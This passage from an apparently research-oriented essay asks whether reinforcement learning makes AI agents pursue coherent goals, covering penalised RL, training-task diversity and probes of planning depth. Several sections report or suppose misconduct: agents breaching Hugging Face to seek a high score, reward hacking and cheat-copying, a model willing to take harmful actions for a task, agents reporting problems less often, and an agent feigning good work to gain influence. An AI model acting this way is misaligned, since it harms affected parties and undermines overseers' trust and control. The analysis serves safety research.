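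The chess models do allow a before-and-after comparison of moves, though not of values. Shen and colleagues recorded the probability that a model gave to each legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes made a very unlikely correct move much more likely, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that was already likely. In that last case the model makes the same mistake more often, so its errors become more consistent and its error-incoherence falls. This fall does not show that the model has acquired a goal, since only the probability of a wrong move has increased.

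Incidents with deployed agents are harder to interpret but closer to what forecasters worry about. Fortune reports that Redwood Research, a safety group, investigated after OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood described the behaviour as seeking a high score and did not see a longer-term scheme. Anthropic found its Mythos 5 model willing to take harmful actions to complete an assigned task. Both descriptions fit strong pursuit of an aim within a task, but they give no reason to think the aim outlasted the task.

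Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) may make such questions easier to settle. It presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common as RL proceeds. Apollo is mainly interested in traits that lead to misbehaviour, but a researcher could use the framework to track a trait such as "makes the same trade-off in two unrelated tasks" through a run.

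### The optimum of RL with a penalty

If developers spent almost all of a model's training compute on RL, the resulting model would depend on what the training procedure converges to, which is known exactly for a common type of RL.

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model moves away from the one that training started from. Cursor used a penalty of this type for Composer 2. Without one, a model may drift into strange text that happens to score well. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, let $\pi(y)$ be the new probability, and let $r(y)$ be the reward. (In practice the original is often a fine-tuned model, but a base model will do for the example.) Training then seeks the largest value of

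$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the expression turns it into $\beta \ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the best the model can do is to make the divergence zero, which means that $\pi = \pi^*$.

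Suppose the base model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the first earns a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.9 and $0.1e \approx 0.27$, so the probability of the rewarded answer rises from 0.1 to 0.27/1.17, or about 0.23.

| Strength of penalty | Unrewarded answer | Rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before RL | 90% | 10% |
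| $\beta = 1$ | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.04% | 99.96% |
| $\beta$ approaching 0 | 0% | 100% |

With $\beta = 1$, a fully trained model still gives the unrewarded answer three times out of four. More compute won't change this, because the model has already reached its optimum. The base model was nine times as likely to give the unrewarded answer, which has the same effect as an extra reward of $\beta \ln 9$ for that answer. This is 2.2 when $\beta$ is 1, more than the reward of 1 for the other answer, but only 0.22 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Even with $\beta = 0.1$, a rewarded answer that the base model gave once in a million attempts would rise only to about 2%.

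So a share of nearly 100% doesn't imply that the model maximizes reward. It does so only as $\beta$ falls to zero, and developers choose $\beta$ separately from the amount of compute. When two answers earn equal rewards, training at any positive $\beta$ preserves the ratio between their probabilities. If the base model had the fruit trader's cycle of preferences, and no reward depended on fruit, the fully trained model would have the same cycle.

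Some developers remove the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero. Even then, the training objective determines the optimal behaviour only for situations that occur in training. Suppose an agent trains only on software projects and learns to earn the maximum reward on all of them. If it is then asked to manage a clinic's appointments, it might put urgent patients first or simply fill every slot. Either kind of agent would have earned the same reward in training, so the objective can't distinguish between them. What the agent does in the clinic depends on how it generalizes, which more RL on software might not determine, however much is added.

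### Whether the reward becomes the goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a model can collect the maximum reward without wanting reward. During training, a reward changes the model's parameters in ways that strengthen whatever internal process produced the successful behaviour. The model doesn't have to represent the reward or care about it. An agent rewarded for writing programs that pass their tests might end up trying to write correct programs, to pass tests, or to please the person who asked. It might instead have a large set of good programming habits and no general aim.

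This argument is a sound warning against inferring a model's goal from its reward function, but it doesn't show that models never come to aim at the reward or something very close to it. When a scoring rule has gaps, an agent that aims at the score will find them and score higher than one that tries to do the job properly. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on tasks where the model had to reimplement a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the code it needed.

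Those workarounds look like attempts to get a passing score, but they could also come from a habit of using any file that helps, as good engineers often do. A test could separate the two explanations, for example, by using a task where the shortcut passes every check but the user has explained why it would be useless. In the earlier result, agents copied cheats even after an audit had penalized them, which is some evidence against a steady desire for reward, at least in those models.

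### Which preferences a reward can express

If a model did adopt its reward as its goal, it would maximize expected total reward, with total reward as its utility function over histories. This leaves open which coherent preferences developers could instil this way.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions. The preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which provide a utility function $u$, and one further condition about time. Let $tA$ mean a step of experience $t$ followed by the future $A$. The condition is that for any futures $A$ and $B$,

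$$u(tA) - u(tB) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Putting the same step $t$ in front of two futures, $A$ and $B$, multiplies the difference between their values by a factor, $\gamma(t)$, that depends only on the step. Rearranging gives $u(tA) - \gamma(t)u(A) = u(tB) - \gamma(t)u(B)$, so each side has the same value whatever future follows $t$. If we call that value $r(t)$, then $u(tA) = r(t) + \gamma(t)u(A)$. The value of a history is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest, which is the form that RL uses.

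Someone can have coherent preferences and still break this condition. A diner might prefer fish to meat on most days, but meat to fish after a day of eating fish. The earlier meal reverses the preference, while a discount can only weaken or strengthen it.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that some tasks have no suitable reward if the reward can depend only on the current situation and action. Behaving consistently is one such task. Suppose an agent works for two hospitals and can be careful or fast in each. The developer would accept care in both or speed in both, but not a mixture. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make care and speed equally good in each hospital, so it makes the mixtures optimal too. The developer therefore has to reward one particular trade-off in both hospitals or score the two jobs together.

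Cursor does the former with effort. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for Composer 2 that grows with $x$, a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns that the model uses:

$$\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

The constants $k$ and $q$ control how quickly the penalty levels off. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the first three units of effort add 2 to the penalty, while three more units after the first 99 add only 0.3. The model therefore learns to spend little effort on easy requests and more on hard ones, under a single rule for how much effort is worthwhile. A model that fully learned this rule would apply it consistently across Cursor's coding tasks, but the rule doesn't cover how to weigh a customer's privacy against a faster program, or how much effort is worthwhile outside programming.

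## Diversity of training tasks

A model learns a trade-off from a reward only on the tasks where developers apply that reward, so training on many more kinds of task might make the model's aims more general. A model trained on one kind of work can rely on habits that suit it, but one trained on thousands of kinds may need a more flexible ability, such as taking a goal and working out how to reach it.

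### What to count

Suppose a developer takes one accounting program and makes 10,000 coding tasks from it by planting a mistake in a different date calculation each time. The model has the same tools, files and tests in every task. After a few hundred tasks it may have learned to look in the date functions, and the rest add little. The developer can truthfully report 10,000 tasks, but they cover only one environment, one domain, perhaps three or four distinct skills, and the single goal of making the tests pass.

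The variety of goals matters most for coherence and is the hardest of these to count. Rewriting the accounting program in 50 languages would add environments but no new goals, while a single simulated office could supply many goals, such as cutting costs one day and keeping every client the next.

Counting the kinds of task is also misleading when some kinds have far more tasks than others. The formula that Graham and colleagues used to calculate the effective number of positions in a model's answers also works for kinds of task. If 9,900 of the 10,000 tasks are date repairs and ten other kinds have ten tasks each, the set has 11 kinds of task, but the effective number is only 1.08.

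He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much each type of variety improves an agent. They trained open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and took the negative logarithm of the success rate on held-out tasks as the loss, $L$. They then fitted

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where $D$ is the amount of one ingredient, $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however much of it the developer adds, and $K$ is a constant. A larger exponent $\alpha$ means that adding more of the ingredient helps more.

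| What the developer adds | Exponent | Cut in removable loss from doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| New content in the same setting | 0.07 | 5% |
| More attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 7% |
| New tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15% to 17% |
| New tools, rules or scoring | 0.28 | 18% |
| New worlds, such as another app or code repository | 0.44 | 26% |

The date repairs belong in the top row because the researchers' example of new content is another issue in the same repository. New tasks did better than new content partly because the researchers removed near-duplicates before counting tasks. Adding tasks brought almost no gain when there were few environments.

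They also varied the number of distinct worlds while holding compute, the number of environments and the amount of training signal fixed. One run used 64 variants of a single code repository, and another used eight variants of each of eight repositories. Success on unfamiliar repositories rose from 18.0% with one training repository to 26.1% with eight.

More varied training also improved results in other comparisons, though the gains varied widely. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, reports an imitation-training experiment that used the same base model and 1,000 examples in each condition. Success on an office automation test was 12.83% after training in single-service environments and 33.33% after training in environments that combined several services. In *Forge* (2026), a model trained on ten kinds of optimization problem scored 53.6 on unrelated tests, against 53.0 for one trained on three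 kinds with about the same total amount of data.

Training in one domain can also improve abilities in others. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), large-scale reinforcement learning on coding also improved the model's mathematics and general reasoning. All these experiments measured task success, which is evidence of ability but not of consistent trade-offs.

### Counts from technical reports

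Several reports, including *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026) and *Rufus-Air* (2026), give the number of tasks or environments used to train a model. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give figures in *Avalon-M1* for a model they trained to work in teams with copies of itself. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives a figure for Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

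| Model | Reported number |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 coding tasks, 5,908 code-interpreter tasks, and 4,417 general tasks in 1,827 environments |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Over 100,000 coding tasks |
| GLM-5 | Thousands of command-line environments |
| Rufus-Air | 10,000 tool-use tasks in 1,000 environments |
| Avalon-M1-Mini | 2,201,439 tasks in 147 environments |
| Kimi K3 | 51 million sandboxes |

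These numbers are not comparable. An environment holds about 15,000 tasks on average in the Avalon collection and 2.4 in DeepSeek's general set, so the two groups must mean different things by "environment". DeepSeek also describes building tens of thousands of software environments, each for repairing a particular issue from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By that convention, the 10,000 date repairs could count as 10,000 environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter convention, under which an environment is new only if its rules change.

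The sandbox figure indicates how much practice the model had, but it is weak evidence of how varied that practice was. A sandbox is an isolated temporary computer in which an agent can work, and developers start a fresh one for each attempt or group of attempts at a task. With one sandbox per attempt, 5,100 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks would use 51 million sandboxes.

Developers also discard much of what they collect. Of Rufus-Air's 10,000 tasks, about 2,000 passed filters for quality and difficulty. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes cutting a pool of 14,399 environments to about 3,500. Zarov and colleagues trained on 30,509 of their tasks, or 1.4%. A forecaster who compared one developer's raw collection with another's filtered set could misjudge the relative number of tasks by a factor of four or more, even before considering what the tasks contain.

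Diversity is very probably rising, though these counts can't show how fast. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes rapid growth in the number and variety of training environments between DeepSeek's V3 and V4 models. It attributes essentially all of the latest post-training gains to larger, more varied and more checkable data and environments, with no new training algorithm. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 companies that sell environments and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, often for about $20,000 each.

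A developer could track diversity by applying one rule to its training sets and reporting the number of worlds, the effective number of task kinds and the number of distinct goals. The rule would have to stay the same from one model to the next, and outsiders would need to see it.

### What competence at many goals requires

Maximizing expected utility requires probabilities as well as utilities, and training on varied goals is provably connected to the probabilities. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at enough multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works.

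The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. For each state and action, the probability of moving to each possible next state is fixed. Every state is reachable from every other. A table of all the transition probabilities is a world model because it is enough to simulate the environment.

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. Two numbers describe its competence:

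- Goal depth, $n$, is the number of sub-goals that must be achieved in order to satisfy a goal. "Go to the lobby, then the third floor, then back to the lobby" has a depth of 3.
- The failure rate, $\delta$, limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth $n$, it must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

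The proof derives the probabilities from how the agent acts when given either-or goals. Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with an unreliable lift, and an observer wants to know how often the robot expects the lift to work.

1. The observer tells the robot to try the lift ten times, returning to the lobby after each attempt.
2. The robot can satisfy the goal in either of two ways. The lift must work at most $r$ times, or it must work more than $r$ times. The robot has to commit to one of these, and its actions show which.
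3. The observer repeats the request with $r$ set to 0, then 1, and so on up to 10.
4. The robot should choose "more than $r$" while $r$ is low and switch to "at most $r$" once that becomes the better bet. The switch comes at the median number of successes, which reveals the probability.

If the lift works 70% of the time, it has a 65% chance of working more than six times, so a perfect agent chooses that option when $r$ is 6. When $r$ is 7, the lift has a 62% chance of working at most seven times, so the agent switches to that option. The observer estimates the lift's success probability as 7/10. Any true value between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, and more attempts would narrow that range.

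An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the failure rate limits how badly it can choose. With $\delta = 0.1$, its chance of success must be at least 90% of the best chance available. It therefore can't choose "at most six" when that gives it a 35% chance and the alternative gives it 65%.

In general, if $P$ is the true transition probability and $\hat P$ is the estimate that the observer recovers, the theorem guarantees that

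$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with $P = 0.5$ and an optimal agent, a goal depth of 51 gives an error of at most $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.1$. Reducing the bound to 0.01 requires competence at goals of depth 5,001.

| Goal depth | Failure rate | Largest possible error when $P = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5,001 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

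The last row shows how much depth matters. An agent with only a hundredth of the best achievable chance of success on goals 5,001 steps deep must still know the probability to within 0.1. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an event that happens once in a thousand tries, a depth of 51 allows an error of about 0.006, six times the event's probability.

A second theorem covers myopic agents, which only have to bring about a desired state with their next action. A myopic agent can do this perfectly without such a model. If one door leads to the right room 90% of the time and another 20% of the time, the agent picks the first door. It would pick the same door if the figures were 60% and 50%, so its choice reveals only which door is better. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover useful limits on the transition probabilities from a perfect myopic agent's behaviour.

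The researchers tested the recovery method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from recorded sequences of random actions, and those with longer recordings could handle deeper goals. The average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the goal depth an agent could handle, as the bound predicts. The error fell this way even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The researchers varied the agents' experience but not the diversity of the goals they trained on.

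This theorem depends more on the depth of the goals than on their variety. To find one transition probability, the observer needs only a small family of nearly identical goals that differ in $r$. More varied goals extend the model to more of the environment, because the observer can't learn about the stairs by asking about the lift. Richens and colleagues combine their result with earlier work to show that adapting to new environments requires knowledge of cause and effect that an agent doesn't need to achieve every goal in a fixed environment.

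The theorem is also limited outside toy environments because it assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, which no office agent can. It proves only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### An agent that pursues whatever it is told

If training covered every possible goal at every depth and the failure rate fell to zero, the delivery robot's behaviour would reflect almost exact probabilities for everything its actions might cause. If asked to get a parcel to the third floor, it would act as if success had a utility of 1 and failure 0. If later asked to keep parcels off the third floor, it would use the same probabilities with the utilities reversed.

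Such an agent maximizes expected utility for each goal it receives, but its utility function changes with the request. It therefore fails the requirement of having one utility function that stays fixed across contexts. In the limit of task diversity, training gives the agent the probabilities used in expected-utility theory, but the utilities are still an input.

In an either-or choice, both options would satisfy the goal equally well, so the agent chooses between them only by their chances of success. Although repeatedly picking one option over another might look like a preference, the agent could answer every question of this type correctly without any view about whether a delivered parcel is worth a scratched wall.

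Savage's theorem infers both a utility function and a set of beliefs from an agent's preferences, and the beliefs need not be true. Richens and colleagues instead start from a known goal and competent behaviour, and recover a world model that gives the environment's actual probabilities. They compare this with planning, which produces behaviour from a goal and a world model, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from behaviour and a world model. Because their result needs the goal as an input, it can't also be used to discover an agent's goal.

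The theorem assumes that every request specifies exactly what counts as success, which the instructions for a long, open-ended job can't do. Competence at a million precise goals doesn't determine what an agent does when its instructions leave something unspecified. If the agent had a persistent motive, it would most likely appear in those choices.

### Whether many goals favour one motive

There is a serious argument that diverse training would produce a motive that helps with every task, such as getting a high score. Suppose that a separate habit for each task takes up 1 unit of a network's capacity, while a general procedure for pursuing goals takes 500 units plus 0.1 for each task. With 100 tasks, the habits use less capacity (100 units against 510), but with 10,000 tasks, the general procedure does (1,500 units against 10,000). If training tends to find the solution that uses less capacity,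 more variety should favour the general procedure, and such a motive might be the simplest thing to build that procedure around.

However, the general procedure could be to pursue whatever the instructions ask for, rather than a motive of the agent's own, such as getting a high score. Both earn the same reward wherever the scoring is sound, so adding more soundly scored tasks doesn't separate them.

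If 1% of 100,000 tasks are faulty and give a higher score for ignoring the instructions, a score-seeking agent outscores one that follows the instructions on 1,000 tasks. A developer that adds environments faster than it can check them may therefore strengthen the score-seeking motive that the argument predicts, while a developer that adds only sound environments may not.

Training on varied tasks discourages motives other than obedience. An agent that always wanted one company to succeed would lose reward on every task that asked it to help a competitor. But it could avoid that loss by doing each task well to gain influence later, and its training scores would then match an obedient agent's.

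The Avalon experiment gives some evidence of how a tendency can spread beyond the training tasks. The agents trained in 147 environments as members of an organisation, with a lead agent and up to eight specialists all sharing one reward for the organisation's results. The researchers tested checkpoints in three scenarios that called for reporting a problem to people outside the organisation. Over training, reporting declined persistently in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, but dipped and then recovered in the whistleblowing scenario.

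Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, but they did not isolate the cause. A growing motive to serve the organisation would also explain the decline, but it fits less well with the agents' refusals, which stayed almost universal. No agent joined the cyberattack, and at every checkpoint at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. A habit of using internal channels would explain both results without any new goal. The earlier finding that most models' cheating did not continue outside its original context is also evidence against a persistent desire for reward.

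Graham and colleagues found that mixing ordinary examples into narrow training sets restored the consistency of fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models. This is the closest evidence on variety and consistency, and it suggests that variety can protect coherence that a model already has. However, the finding rests on only a few trials and concerns answers to questions, not goals.

The runs that He and colleagues compared at equal compute would make a better test. A researcher could give the model trained on one repository and the model trained on eight the same conflict between speed and safety in several unrelated jobs, stating which matters more in only some of the instructions. If the model trained on eight repositories followed explicit priorities more closely but still varied in its choices when none was given, diversity would have made it better at taking on goals. If it made the same trade-off in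 every job where no priority was given, and sometimes kept to it against explicit instructions, that would be evidence of a motive of its own.

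## Planning depth inside the network

Two agents may make the same choice, one because it has worked out what would happen five steps later and the other from habit. Researchers often can't tell them apart by their behaviour, so they look inside the network. To measure planning depth, they need to show that the network represents future outcomes and that it uses those representations, which is much harder to show.

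### Reading activations and changing them

When a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe, like those that recovered an agent's map of its grid, learns to read facts from these numbers. A linear probe multiplies the activations $h$ by a table of weights $W$, adds constants $b$, and converts the results into probabilities:

$$\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

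To look for a plan, a researcher might train a probe to predict the last word of a line of verse from a model's activations just before the model starts the line. If the probe predicts accurately on new lines, the activations contain information about the later word.

That information need not be a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe a model that counts in twos. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, although the counting takes no planning. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that the network may only have stored how parts of its environment are related, or that the probe may have learned to work out the answer itself. To check for the second problem, researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights and see how much worse it does.

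A network may contain information that it doesn't use. To test whether it uses the information, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and replace some activations in one run with those from the other. They can also set some activations to zero (ablation) or push them in a chosen direction (steering). A large enough change will spoil any output, so a good experiment compares the effect with that of a similar change elsewhere in the network.

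### Look-ahead in games

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used these methods on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. They studied only the network, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass through its layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not.

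A probe identified the square where the third move (the player's next turn, after the opponent's reply) would land 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The researchers also replaced the network's activations for that square with those from a slightly altered position. In one layer, the average effect was large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most sensitive of the 61 squares with no special role would have cut it only to about 37%.

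Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth and seventh moves in the same network, though the probe was much less accurate for the seventh. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in some types of position and almost none in others, so a single number for Leela's planning depth would depend on which positions the researcher chose. The network also computed alternative lines of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares important to one good line, it often switched to another.

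In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent with no built-in model of the game. For each square, the paper's probes predicted how the agent would next step onto it and which way it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions map the agent's intended route through the rest of the level, so the plan's length depends on the level.

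Bush and colleagues steered the agent by adding the directions their probes had learned. In the network's last layer, this made the agent take a longer route than it needed in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random directions. For routes along which the agent pushed a box, the success rate was 80.6%, compared with 4.1% for random directions. The researchers also tested checkpoints taken every million steps early in training. As the probes became better at decoding the agent's plans, the agent benefited more from extra time to think before its first move. Developers could use probes to track planning during training, at least in a simple game.

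A network can look ahead correctly and still not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles where Leela's intermediate layers favoured the right move but its final output did not. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. Probes and patching showed that look-ahead was still working, but the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. Steering against that preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Leela planned about as deeply on these puzzles as when it played correctly, but a learned preference for safe play determined its move.

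### Latent planning in language models

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning, which is planning that a language model doesn't write down. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it to produce that word (forward planning). The same representation must cause the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). For example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and may fail to name the city if a researcher removes that representation. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so the model has probably not planned backward.

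In their simplest test, a model continues the phrase "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" over "a". Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

The researchers then used auxiliary networks to split the activations into features, most of which each respond to a single idea. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the model chose the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where a model had failed to choose it. The features had almost no effect when the correct article was "a", which the models chose by default. In a similar test, smaller models could work out that one dog remained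 but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Choosing an article takes only a word or so of foresight. A rhyming couplet takes more, because the second line has to make sense and end with a word that rhymes with the first. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is forward planning. But the words before the new rhyme didn't lead into it any better than the original words had. A few features in the larger models did prepare short phrases, such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that latent planning grows with scale but that even their largest model seldom plans several words ahead.

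They also suggest a reason for this. In pretraining, the model always receives the correct previous words, so it never has to continue from its own badly prepared sentence. In reinforcement learning (RL), it must continue from what it wrote, which may create more pressure to plan. If so, planning depth should rise with the share of compute used for RL, but comparing models of different sizes can't test this.

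Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave couplets to models from three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In all three families, these activations contained more information about the coming rhyme in the largest models than in the smallest. But replacing the activations (patching) changed the rhyme 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and almost never in the other models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

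The other models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. A model can rhyme this way without planning the second line, by looking back at that word when it needs a rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the information that determined the rhyme moved from that word to the line break about halfway through the layers, mostly through five small components of the network. The 63% figure is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%) because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. It also measures only which rhyme the model produced, not whether the earlier words prepared for it.

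The probes alone suggest that planning depth rises with model size in all three families, but the interventions support this for only one model. A probe that takes little enough compute to run on every checkpoint could therefore show a trend in planning that isn't there.

### Answers without written reasoning

Another approach is to forbid written reasoning and see which problems a model can still solve. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses planning tasks in which each increase in difficulty requires repeating the same computation one more time, so a model can't score above chance with a shortcut.

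*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks. "No-CoT" means that the model answers without first writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought. The tests come from *Think Fast*, a 2026 study that estimated a 50% time horizon of 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and predicted that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

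That estimate is rough because the tests had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, so the researchers added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed it would fail them all. This lowered the estimate on short-answer tests from 150 minutes to 19. Leaving out the tests where Astra's results didn't vary gave an estimate of 9 minutes. The gains were also uneven. From GPT-5.5 to Astra, accuracy rose from 34% to 78% on chess puzzles, but only from 25% to 31% on Sudoku.

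A smaller experiment, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, shows how performance falls as a chain of reasoning gets longer. In the four questions in the table below, the model had to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. To find the inventor, it had to identify a capital city and the person its airport is named after. Each row adds a step.

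| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The post puts Astra's limit at about four or five steps when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. It suggests that Astra's network may use looping, which means sending information through some of its layers more than once. The test was informal, with 24 questions, and recalling a chain of facts isn't the same as choosing an action for its consequences. But a network must be able to carry out successive steps internally to plan without writing.

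Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* measures how much room a design leaves for such steps. It counts the longest chain of basic operations that the network can perform without passing through readable text. For a standard language model with $L$ layers, $d$ activations per word and a maximum input of $n$ words (or pieces of words), the depth is roughly

$$L\,(4\log_2 d + \log_2 n + 17)$$

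with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 activations and an input of 131,072 words has a depth of $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160$. Doubling the number of activations raises this by only 5%, while running everything through the layers twice doubles it. Redwood Research found little growth in open models in recent years, because developers have added computation mainly through written reasoning. Developers can calculate this number before training starts, but it gives only an upper limit. A network with room for thousands of operations might use none of them to plan.

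### Plans that the model writes down

Training an agent to write better plans could reduce the planning depth inside its network even as the agent as a whole plans further ahead. Suppose an agent has to move 40 departments to a new payroll system. It writes a 40-step plan in a file and reads one line before each action, so at any moment the network may represent only the next step. Written reasoning presumably explains much of the gap between Astra's horizon of under an hour and the 27 hours that METR reports for agents allowed to write, although the two sets of tasks differ.

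In the grid-world study described earlier, a probe could predict the agent's next move more easily after the agent had reasoned in text. Researchers who measure internal depth therefore need to report whether they did so before or after the model wrote anything.

Some planning may happen in hidden reasoning that spans several forward passes and doesn't appear in the visible text. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores in unfamiliar environments whose rules the model must discover. Astra scored 62.7% when it kept only the notes it chose to carry forward, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The software also handled long conversations differently, so preserving the hidden reasoning may not account for the whole gain.

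The logic of activation patching applies equally to written plans. A researcher could change step 30 of the payroll plan, for instance by swapping two departments, and see whether the agent follows the altered version. If it keeps to the original order, the file recorded a plan that the agent held elsewhere.

### Depth as a design choice

Developers can also train a network to look ahead by a chosen number of steps. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had a network feed its activations back into itself several times before choosing the next word. They trained each of these hidden steps to predict one of the upcoming words. Accuracy rose from 12.5% to 35.5% on full-sized Sudoku puzzles, but only from 18.5% to 21.5% on mazes.

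Making a network larger doesn't necessarily let it plan further ahead. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) studied systems that plan by predicting a series of future states. Giving the predictor 81 times as much capacity improved its predictions but did not let the system plan further ahead. Training the predictor on its own successive predictions helped, though the benefit soon levelled off.

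None of these studies compared planning depth with a direct measure of coherence. Noci and colleagues' method would make that comparison easier than it is for the other model measurements, because researchers could set the depth. They could train copies of a model on the same data with 0, 5 and 20 hidden steps, then give each copy the seven-step ladder test. The copies with more steps would also use more computation, so the experiment would need a control group that used the same amount of computation without predicting later words.

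### When one step is enough

Deeper search doesn't always indicate a better agent. Suppose a robot at a junction can go left to collect 1 coin immediately and end the task, or go right through a corridor of four squares and collect 10 coins on its fifth move. Each move of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, so going right is worth $0.9^4 \times 10 \approx 6.56$ coins, and the robot should go right.

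A robot with no knowledge of the corridor has to search five moves ahead to discover this. If it looks only four moves ahead and counts everything beyond as zero, it goes left. But suppose it has an exact value function, which gives the total future reward available from each square. The best action in situation $s$ is then the one that achieves the maximum in

$$V(s) = \max_a\left[r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

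where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is 0.9 here. The first corridor square has a value of 7.29, so going right is worth $0.9 \times 7.29 = 6.56$, and going left is worth 1. The robot needs to look only one move ahead.

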